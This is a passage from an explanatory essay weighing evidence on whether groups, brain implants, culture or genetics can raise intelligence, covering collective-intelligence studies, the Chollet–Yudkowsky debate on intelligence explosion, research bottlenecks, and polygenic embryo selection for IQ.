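Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, studied 699 people in 192 groups to test whether some groups do better than others across many kinds of task, as some people do. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, about as much as *g* does for individuals. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*.

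The 43% shows little more than that the scores were modestly correlated. With five unrelated tasks, each factor would account for 20% on average. If the average correlation is 0.28, the main factor should account for about (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or 42%.

A group's *c* score predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while its members' average intelligence hardly predicted this at all. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results using an architectural design task. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (0.19). *c* was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

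The weak correlation does not show that clever members are unimportant. The average IQ of three random people varies much less than individual IQs do, with a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √3, or about 9 points. Most of the groups therefore had similar average IQs, and a correlation within that narrow range does not show how three people with IQs of 140 would do.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor, which accounted for 44% of the differences on average. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), measures of how members worked together were about twice as important for predicting *c* as their individual skill.

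Woolley was one of Riedl's co-authors, and the 22 studies all came from their research programme. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that the analysis left out other people's studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. In an earlier review, *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor every time they tried, while all independent attempts had partly or completely failed.

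Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six of the samples and found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had not been trying. A group that makes no effort does badly at everything, which creates a correlation between otherwise unrelated tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation.

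Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accept that some groups do better than others across different tasks, but argue that this is because their members are cleverer. In three studies of 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group performance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between individual IQ and group performance, compared with the 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues had found.

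The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap. Bates and Gupta used material from intelligence tests, such as Raven's matrices and words with missing letters, while Woolley and colleagues included tasks that depend on cooperation, such as joint typing. Blanchard's study also used problems with one right answer, and pairs did better if their members were able and confident, while social sensitivity mattered less. The idea of a single factor has also weakened among its supporters. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning fitted the results well.

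Even if *c* is real, it only ranks groups against one another, just as *g* ranks people. Such a ranking can exist at any level of ability, so it does not show that groups are more intelligent than individuals. A real *c* would offer a way to improve groups without improving anybody's brain, for example by getting members to share the talking more equally. Nobody has shown that this can make an ordinary group outstanding.

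### Kasparov against the world

Groups in laboratories are small, and their members have usually just met. In 1999 Microsoft organised a much larger test, in which Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the moves, with a day for each move. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

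Most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov quickly if they had played him alone, so the team played far above the level of its average member. It also seems to have played above the level of its best-known member, Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's official advisers. Krush collected other players' analysis from public forums and turned it into recommendations, which the voters followed for about 40 moves in a row. Her rating was more than 400 points below Kasparov's, and a player that far behind can expect to score less than 10% of the points.

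It is hard to say how much of this strength came from combining minds. The players had a day for each move, far longer than in a normal game, and many checked their ideas with chess programs. Kasparov had the same advantages and could also read his opponents' discussion. The vote itself probably added little. Krush and a few other strong players did most of the analysis, and the other voters helped mainly by recognising that it was good.

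The organisation was also fragile. Near the end, Krush's recommendation for one move arrived too late for many voters to see it, and the team chose a losing move. Later crowds have done a little better. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, drew a similar game against about 143,000 people. Both games suggest that a very large crowd with good advisers can come close to the best individual, but neither crowd won.

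### The Polymath project

Mathematicians have tried something similar on unsolved problems. In January 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics together in public, with everyone posting even their half-formed ideas. He proposed finding a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. If a player marks any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, the marks must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. The theorem already had a proof, but it relied on advanced methods from another field.

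Gowers announced after 37 days that the group had probably succeeded. By then 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments, totaling about 170,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take over 11 hours. Communication is less of a burden here than it would be if each person held a separate discussion with every other, because everybody reads the same one. But the amount to read still grows with every contributor, and a discussion among 5,000 people would be impossible to follow.

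A later Polymath project makes it easier to separate what the group added from what individuals did. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. Within months, a Polymath group had lowered this limit to 4,680 by improving each part of his argument. James Maynard, also working alone, then lowered it to 600 with a different method. Terence Tao, a leading member of the group, found the same idea independently. The group then adopted Maynard's method and lowered the limit to 246.

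In this case individuals supplied the two main ideas, and the group was extremely good at getting the most out of them, which made the work faster. It is less clear that the group could solve problems its best members could never have solved alone, since those members included the Fields Medalists Gowers and Tao. Several other Polymath projects faded out without reaching their goal, though one of them, on a question by Paul Erdős, produced a partial result that Tao used when he solved the problem himself in 2015.

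People in groups can be more reliable, search more widely and work faster than any of them could alone, so the no-gain premise is too strong if it means that groups add nothing. But in these cases the members still had to understand each step with an ordinary brain, and no group showed a general intelligence far above that of its best members. These cases don't settle whether a whole civilisation does.

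### Brains joined by devices

Groups are limited partly by having to put thoughts into words, which a direct link between brains might avoid. In the best-known experiment with people, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (*BrainNet*, 2018) linked the brains of people in five groups of three to play a simple version of Tetris. Each group had to decide whether to rotate a falling block so that it would fit a gap in the line below.

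Two of the three, the Senders, could see the whole screen. A Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to send "rotate", or at one flashing 15 times a second to send "do not rotate". Electrodes on the Sender's scalp picked up the matching rhythm in the brain. A computer passed the decision to the third person, the Receiver, who could not see the gap. A magnetic coil over the back of the Receiver's head stimulated the visual part of the brain so that the Receiver saw a flash of light for "rotate" and nothing for "do not rotate". The Receiver also chose by looking at one of two flashing lights. The Senders saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

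The groups made the right decision in 13 of 16 rounds on average, where guessing would give eight. The researchers also made one Sender's message wrong in 10 of the 16 rounds, and the Receivers gradually learned to trust the other Sender.

Very little information passed between these brains. Each signal was a yes or a no, so it could carry at most one bit. Because of mistakes, the reliable Sender conveyed about 0.34 bits per signal and the unreliable one about 0.05. Jiang and colleagues estimated that their method could exaggerate these figures by about 0.045 and called this negligible, but it is nearly all of the unreliable Sender's 0.05. With 32 signals from each Sender, the Receiver got about 12 bits in the whole session, which is enough to spell two or three letters and less than the Senders could have conveyed by saying their answers aloud.

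Researchers can use more direct methods on animals. In 2015 Pais-Vieira and colleagues linked the brains of three or four rats at a time through electrodes implanted in the area that handles touch. The electrodes recorded activity and delivered small pulses of current. In one task, the researchers turned changes in temperature and air pressure recorded at a local airport into patterns of pulses, and read a forecast of rain from the rats' combined responses. The linked rats did as well as single rats or better.

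The rats didn't know that they were forecasting the weather or that other rats were involved. The researchers decided what each pulse stood for and how to combine the responses, so they did most of the problem-solving. The experiment shows that brain tissue can act as a component in a computing system, but it doesn't show several minds merging into a more capable one.

Research on linking human brains has advanced slowly since then. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the BrainNet design as its example and leaves larger networks of brains to future technology. No linked brains have become much smarter, but this is weak evidence about what is possible, because a link that carries 12 bits per session cannot show what one carrying millions of bits per second would do.

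### How fast information gets in and out of a person

A faster link between brains would help only if slow communication holds people back. In 2019 Coupé and colleagues measured how fast people convey information by speaking. They recorded 170 speakers of 17 languages reading the same texts, and estimated how much information an average syllable carries by how hard it is to predict from the previous one. Speakers of some languages produce many more syllables per second than others, but each syllable carries less information. These differences nearly cancel out, so speakers of all 17 languages convey close to 39 bits per second.

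The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have argued that human behaviour as a whole is slower still, at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. They give similar figures for other skills, such as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. Measured the same way, ordinary speech carries about 13 bits per second. Coupé's figure is higher because a syllable is harder to guess from the previous syllable alone than from the whole sentence.

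By contrast, Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second. The brain discards nearly all of this, and they don't think anyone fully understands why. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that 10 bits per second describes only deliberate choices and leaves out the brain's constant unconscious control of movement and balance. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of everything the brain does, but someone who wants to share ideas is interested in deliberate thought.

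If deliberate thought runs at about 10 bits per second, speech is already fast enough to keep up with it, and a better link would carry no more information. Zheng and Meister apply this to Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants partly to speed up communication between people and computers. They predict that an implant would let him communicate at about 10 bits per second, which he can already do by telephone. The weak point in this argument is that the rate is measured from people's words and actions, and a thought might contain much more than a person can express through them. Only a direct recording could show whether it does.

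### Brain implants in 2026

The best implants now let people with paralysis speak or use a computer, but none gives a healthy person an ability beyond the normal range. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak while electrodes recorded her brain activity, though the computer got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Neuralink reported about 20 recipients at the start of 2026, most of them paralysed by injury or motor neurone disease.

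Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. The main success so far is the cochlear implant, which has given some hearing to more than a million deaf people by stimulating the nerve from the ear. A 2018 experiment by Hampson and colleagues came closer to improving thought itself. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while epilepsy patients were remembering pictures correctly. They then stimulated the same area with a pattern based on each patient's own recordings, and memory scores rose by about 35%. But the experiment had only a few patients, and many people with this kind of epilepsy already have poor memories, so the stimulation, like the cochlear implant, may have repaired a deficit rather than improved normal ability.

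### Bostrom's case against implants

The case against brain implants as a route to superintelligence rests mostly on theory, because experiments have tested so little. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives four reasons for doubt, which *SRG 4* summarises. The most practical is that surgery can cause infection, bleeding and damage to the brain. A person who cannot move or speak may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has much more to lose. This objection could weaken as surgeons get better at inserting finer electrodes or reach the brain through blood vessels.

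Bostrom also argues that healthy people already have excellent connections to the outside world. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Someone who wants to look up a fact can read it from a screen without surgery. An implant would have to do much better than this to be worth having, and it is hard to imagine how it would for anything a person could simply see or hear.

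His third reason is that getting information in and out of the brain is probably not the main limit on human thinking. Someone who received a textbook in one second would still have to understand it with the same brain as before. The work on information rates supports this.

Patients with "split brains" provide some further support. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Careful tests can show that what one half sees no longer reaches the other, yet the patients' IQ scores usually stay about the same. If losing 200 million connections within a brain lowers measured intelligence so little, adding as many between two brains might not raise it much either. The comparison is imperfect because the two halves had already shared a lifetime of learning, and deeper connections between them remain.

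Bostrom's last reason applies most directly to linked brains. Computers can exchange files because they use common formats, but each brain stores ideas in its own way. The cells that respond to the idea of a dog in one person have no exact counterparts in another. To send the idea, a device would have to translate it into a shared code and then into the receiving brain's own format, as people already do when they talk.

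Bostrom considers the reply that an adult's brain might learn to interpret signals from an implant, just as a baby's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes without instructions. He answers that if the brain can learn to read any regular pattern, engineers could show it the same pattern on a screen instead. This is a good answer for facts and pictures, but it is weaker for knowledge that people can't express, such as how a chess master senses that a position is dangerous, because nobody knows how to put that on a screen.

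Another reply is that a computer could do the translating. In 2011 Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were watching the same film and found a mathematical way to align their patterns of brain activity. After this alignment, a program trained on other people's scans could identify which scene a new person was watching about as well as one trained on that person's own scans. Different brains therefore seem to encode experience in more similar ways than Bostrom's argument suggests, at least for what people see. But these scans average over many thousands of cells, and they only read the brain. To pass on a thought, a device would also have to write the matching pattern into a second brain, cell by cell, whereas the coil in BrainNet could only make the receiver see a flash of light.

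## Whether civilisation is already the enhanced mind

Language, writing and trade already link billions of human minds without electrodes. Several writers on AI think the great gain from networking came long ago, and that people overlook it because they grew up with it. If they are right, the premise that networking human minds has brought no great gain is false. Most of these writers still doubt that AI will bring an intelligence explosion.

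### What people gained from a shared culture

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes history as a series of intelligence explosions, none of which required better brains. Language let each generation start from what the previous one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy preserved knowledge and procedures beyond any one lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and the paper concludes that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. The scribe's ignorance is weak evidence for this, because someone else may have understood the system, as an architect understands a building that a labourer working on it may not.

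Tools for thinking are a better example. Ted Chiang names double-entry bookkeeping and the Cartesian coordinate system in a 2021 New Yorker essay, quoted in Choe Lab (2021). He thinks people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but they have more of these tools and use the simple ones to invent more powerful ones.

Without coordinates, finding where a straight line crosses a circle takes a careful drawing or a geometrical argument. Coordinates let us write both as equations, such as *y* = *x* + 1 for the line and *x*² + *y*² = 25 for the circle. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *x*² + *x* − 12 = 0, so *x* is 3 or −4, and the line crosses the circle at (3, 4) and (−4, −3). The same steps work for any line and circle, and a schoolchild can learn them.

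Larger networks of people seem to keep more kinds of tool. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the traditional fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool.

Whether any of this refutes the no-gain premise depends on whether one measures the ability of individuals or of groups. Coordinates let people solve more problems without raising their *g*, so the premise may survive as a claim about individuals. Schooling complicates that claim, because Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Ritchie's other work suggests, though, that the gains are in particular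 skills rather than *g*. The premise is plainly false as a claim about what people can do together, since people with much the same brains as Stone Age foragers now send probes to other planets.

The history of writing also weakens the search premise. Writing is simple to describe and needs little more than wet clay and a stick. But people much like us lived for at least 100,000 years without it and invented it from scratch in only a handful of places, starting about 5,000 years ago. A defender could answer that nobody needed writing before there were cities with taxes to record, but an enormous gain still went unused until the right conditions arose.

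### Why its holders still doubt an explosion

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, calls existing institutions superintelligent. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he told an audience in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that people lack on their own. His example was Kaizen, a Japanese system that gives factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so that they can improve their own part of it. But an orchestra also has capabilities that no musician has alone, so this is a much weaker sense of "superintelligence" than the one in the argument about AI. Weyl argues that AI systems that work apart from people are less useful, and dangerous because they lack feedback, but he does not argue that a superintelligent machine would be hard to build.

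Chiang concludes that if improvement comes from a whole civilisation building on its own inventions, nobody should expect a single program to keep making itself cleverer. His example is a compiler, a program that turns the code programmers write into code a computer can run. Some compilers also make programs run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code and become faster too. But this works only once, because the faster compiler follows the same rules as before and would produce an identical copy if it processed its code again. The example fits programs that apply fixed rules, but it does not cover a program that looks for better rules, tests them and keeps the ones that work, as human researchers do.

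Evans and colleagues are much less sceptical. They expect intelligence to become radically more powerful as billions of people work with even larger numbers of AI agents, and reject only the idea of one mind rising above everyone. Their findings make that idea look more plausible than they allow. They studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their thinking before they answer. The written reasoning contained something like a debate, in which claims made from one viewpoint were questioned and checked from others. Training that rewarded only accuracy made such debates more common, and the debates helped the models answer hard questions. If one model can hold such a debate by itself, a single machine can provide at least some of what people get from society.

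### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a more detailed case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found.

Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of a thinking person. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have read anything. A smart human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". On this view, most human intelligence is outside the skull, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. A better brain would therefore achieve little on its own, which Chollet thinks is why people with extremely high IQs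 do not run the world. Civilisation may one day build an AI cleverer than any person, but he argues that this AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than a person to design something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would show that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees, which also depend on their surroundings. He is right, and psychologists have come close to testing the point by raising chimpanzees like children. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised one called Viki in their home, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, but Nim, a chimpanzee who was taught to sign in the 1970s, learned about 125 signs and never combined them into real sentences. Chollet is right that a brain needs a culture, but how much an animal can learn from a culture depends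 on its brain.

Mind Matters (2018) quotes another of Chollet's arguments, that in billions of trials no human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Billions is far too high a count, because nearly all of those people lived before computers and only a tiny fraction of the rest worked on AI. Chollet also counts people working alone, whereas an AI that could do research as well as one person could run as many copies of itself as the hardware allowed.

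Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the board game Go. Players had improved their understanding of the game for more than 2,000 years, through books, schools and tournaments. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and within three days was far stronger than any human. This refutes the general claim that no single system can get well beyond what civilisation has achieved. But Go is unusually easy to practise, because a program can play millions of games in a few days and the rules determine who won each one. Mathematics is similar in that a computer can check a formal proof, but a drug trial takes months or years however clever its designers are.

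Chollet is on firmer ground with bottlenecks. In a clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but argues that after one part improves, another part starts to hold everything up. Suppose that a fraction *f* of research time goes on thinking and the rest on waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

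1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Thinking a thousand times faster would speed up research about tenfold if thinking took 90% of the time, but only about twofold if it took half. Yudkowsky suggests that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster. By the same arithmetic, that would mean waiting takes up only about 2% of their time now. His estimate looks optimistic, although he adds that such researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

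Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, imagines an AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each of which takes 12 hours to train and test on that many machines. If the AI has to try the ideas one after another, a single round takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, even if it thinks of them all in a second. A bottleneck of this kind would prevent an explosion within days or weeks, but would still allow progress much faster than human researchers could manage.

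### Whether science advances steadily

Chollet cites the history of science as evidence that bottlenecks keep progress from accelerating in practice. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and he calls modern scientific progress "measurably linear", despite growing effort. But there is no agreed unit for measuring progress in physics. Economists have had more success measuring progress in fields where they can count the results.

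*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across several industries. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* (Clancy) reports that research on corn and soybean yields grew at least sixfold, and more than twentyfold on a narrower definition, but the yields did not rise any faster. Wheat and cotton were exceptions for long periods, when steady research effort produced steady growth in yields.

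Clancy doubts that the figures can be explained by researchers turning to other goals, such as chips that use less power. For that to be the explanation, the share of chip research devoted to density would have to have fallen from 100% to about 5%.

These results support Chollet's claim that each step takes more work than the last. But each step in the chip example was a doubling, and twenty doublings, which took about forty years, multiply the number of transistors by about a million. The twentieth doubling added roughly 500,000 times as many transistors as the first, with about 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore accounted for about one-eighteenth as much of a doubling as in the early 1970s, but about 29,000 times as many added transistors. Nobody knows whether doublings or added transistors are the better guide to gains in intelligence.

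Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames bureaucracy, and notes that each new person has to learn everything from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Over the very long run, its growth has been faster than exponential. Robin Hanson has estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years when most were farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial age. The older figures are rough, and wealth is not the same as problem-solving ability, but human progress as a whole has clearly not been linear.

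### Firms that work on their own improvement

The novelist Ramez Naam applied the argument to individual companies in two blog posts in 2014. He argued that a large firm is already a superhuman mind that works on improving itself. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips, so each better chip helps them design the next, yet Intel has never set off an intelligence explosion. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern lists this among Naam's objections but focuses mostly on another, that intelligence meets steeply rising difficulty.

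A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) objected that Intel's collective intelligence, counting people and processors together, was growing exponentially. That was a fair description of the processors' growth, but in an intelligence explosion the growth rate itself would have to rise.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues suggest why Intel's loop of improvement did not explode. If the number of researchers grew 18-fold over twenty doublings, each doubling needed about 16% more researchers than the one before, even with the help of faster computers. Chip companies had to recruit those people, since better chips don't produce more of them. If software could do the researchers' work, twice as much computing power would supply twice as many researchers, far more than the extra 16%, and each doubling would come sooner than the last. This is an idealised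 case, since chip research also needs factories and physical tests, which software can't multiply. Still, Intel's loop depended on a limited supply of human engineers, so its failure to explode is weak evidence about what would happen if software did their work.

Hertling answers Naam in a similar way. He concedes that the first human-level AI would be less intelligent than the tens of thousands of scientists who built it, taken together. But once it existed, people could copy it, which a firm cannot do with its best engineer. He guesses that at most a few thousand people play chess extremely well, whereas the best chess program can run on millions of computers.

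### Whether a firm can have better thoughts or only more of them

*Superintelligence 5*, another guide for the online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that it can divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, however much time they have.

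According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, firms come closest to the collective form. A company can design every part of a smartphone at the same time, but it has to divide every problem into pieces small enough for one person to handle, and no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post, disputes that limit. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, had argued that each brain in an organisation has to fit inside a skull, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post points out that organisations also have warehouses full of computers. But if a firm became far more intelligent because its computers did the thinking, it would have done so by building AI, and its success would be a reason to expect superintelligence.

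The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry, is an extreme case of a problem that people solved in pieces. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in several hundred articles totalling tens of thousands of pages. They could do this because the proof splits into cases, each of which one person can understand. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was finished, but one case had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it only in 2004, with more than 1,000 further pages. People working together can evidently prove something too long for any of them to work out alone, but they may then struggle to tell whether they have finished.

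Other problems are harder to divide. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, and Einstein did have help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop more than fifty years earlier. But somebody still had to see how this geometry could describe gravity, which required one person to understand enough of both.

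A firm or a civilisation can produce better ideas as well as more of them. It can find talented people, let them specialise and give them better tools, such as the mathematics Einstein took from mathematicians. Good notation lets one symbol stand for pages of earlier work. But at least one person still has to understand the crucial parts of a new idea together, and hiring more people does not increase how much any one of them can understand at once. Firms and nations have always worked under this limit, so their record is little evidence of what a mind without it could do.

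## How much room lies above present human intelligence

Drugs and groups have not made anyone vastly more intelligent. The human brain may already be close to its limit, or these may be the wrong tools. Genetics can help decide between these explanations because it could offer another way to raise intelligence. Healthy people differ by 60 IQ points or more, and much of that difference comes from thousands of genetic variants with small effects. No pill could copy their combined effect, so the failure of pills is a poor guide to what a brain with a better set of variants could do.

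### How selection among embryos works

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up many small genetic effects. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of up to several million places where people's DNA differs, they estimate how much the average result rises with each copy of one version. A person's score is

score = Σ *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the number of copies the person carries at place *i* (0, 1 or 2) and *b*ᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy.

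During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a score, and the parents can then choose the embryo that scores highest. This selects one of the children the couple could have had anyway, without changing any genes.

Compared with picking an embryo at random, choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos has an expected gain of

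gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*

Here *E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The other term, *s*, is the spread among siblings of the IQs that the score predicts. If a score explains a fraction *R*² of the variance in IQ across the population, then

*s* = 15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

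The fraction is divided by two because only about half of the genetic variance in a population is among siblings. The other half is between families, so a couple choosing among their own embryos cannot use it. For a score that explains 10% of the variance, *s* is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. The best of ten embryos should then average about 5 points (1.54 × 3.35) more than a random one. The gain grows slowly with more embryos, to about 8 points with a hundred and about 11 with a thousand.

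The real gain is smaller, partly because some of a score's accuracy comes from family circumstances. Well-off parents pass on both genes and advantages, so a variant can be more common among people with high test results even if it does nothing in the brain. Such a variant is useless for choosing between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers therefore need to test a score on pairs of siblings to see how much of its accuracy remains. If a score predicts differences between siblings only three-quarters as strongly as the formula assumes, the gain of 5 points falls to about 4.

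Losses during treatment reduce the gain further. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best polygenic score of 2016 could gain about 3 IQ points. But a model based on two groups of IVF patients gave gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points. Couples typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant.

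### One round of selection and many

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ with a far better score. They assumed a spread among embryos of 7.5 points, which by the formula above implies a score that explains half of the variance in IQ. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, reports a resulting gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. Their other estimates follow.

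| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, five rounds | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | Under 130 |

Several small rounds of selection could achieve much more than one large round. Choosing among 1,000 siblings can only find the best combination of two parents' genes. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, and cross these to make new embryos. The new embryos' scores would vary around a higher average, and the laboratory could select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new sperm and eggs might mature in six months or less. Ten rounds would then take about five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary generations.

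The largest estimate holds only if the score identifies nearly all the variants that matter and stays accurate as each round reshuffles the genes. The variants' effects must also keep adding up, even in combinations that no person has ever had. The embryos must keep differing genetically from one another, or there will be nothing left to select. Crossing close relatives uses up these differences and pairs up harmful recessive genes, so the process would need many unrelated donors. Shulman and Bostrom gave the figures for repeated rounds as upper limits because they expected returns to diminish.

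Nobody can yet make working human eggs or sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Hikabe and colleagues made mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and a small percentage of the resulting embryos grew into healthy pups. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes an early-stage attempt by the start-up Conception to turn human blood cells into eggs. The encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* gives 2036 as the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells.

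### What companies offered in 2026

Parents can already buy a single round of embryo selection. To Vima's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025) reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics charged $8,999 to analyse up to 20 embryos for diseases and for traits such as height and intelligence. In September 2026 the company announced a new intelligence score, which it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this figure is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Compared with having an average embryo, choosing the highest of ten gains about 7 points, and choosing the highest of five gains about 5.

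Nucleus says the score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Putting 0.19 into the formula gives a spread of 4.6 points and a gain of 7.1 points from ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is correct. In 2019, when scores were weaker, Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos.

The 19% includes a correction for an unreliable test. The UK Biobank measured reasoning with a 13-question test lasting a few minutes, and people's results on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. Random errors in the test make the Nucleus score look less accurate than it is, so researchers divide the variance it explains by 0.6. Without this correction, the score would explain about 11% of the variance, and the best of ten embryos would gain between 5 and 6 points. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability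 rather than the result of one short test, but any error in the 0.6 affects the estimated gain.

Correcting for unreliable tests also helps explain why the newest scores seem to exceed a published limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, used sibling data to argue that no score of this kind could explain more than 14% of the variance in IQ, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. If the tests behind that estimate were about as unreliable as the UK Biobank's, the corrected limit would be 23%, or nearly 8 points, and the newest scores would be close to it but still below it. Going further would require better tests or data on rarer variants.

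Herasight, a rival company, tested its own score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. The score predicted differences between siblings 88% as strongly as differences between unrelated people, so family circumstances explain little of its accuracy. The company has kept the score's details secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry is rare in the data. Its effects are about two-thirds as strong in African Americans as in Americans of European descent.

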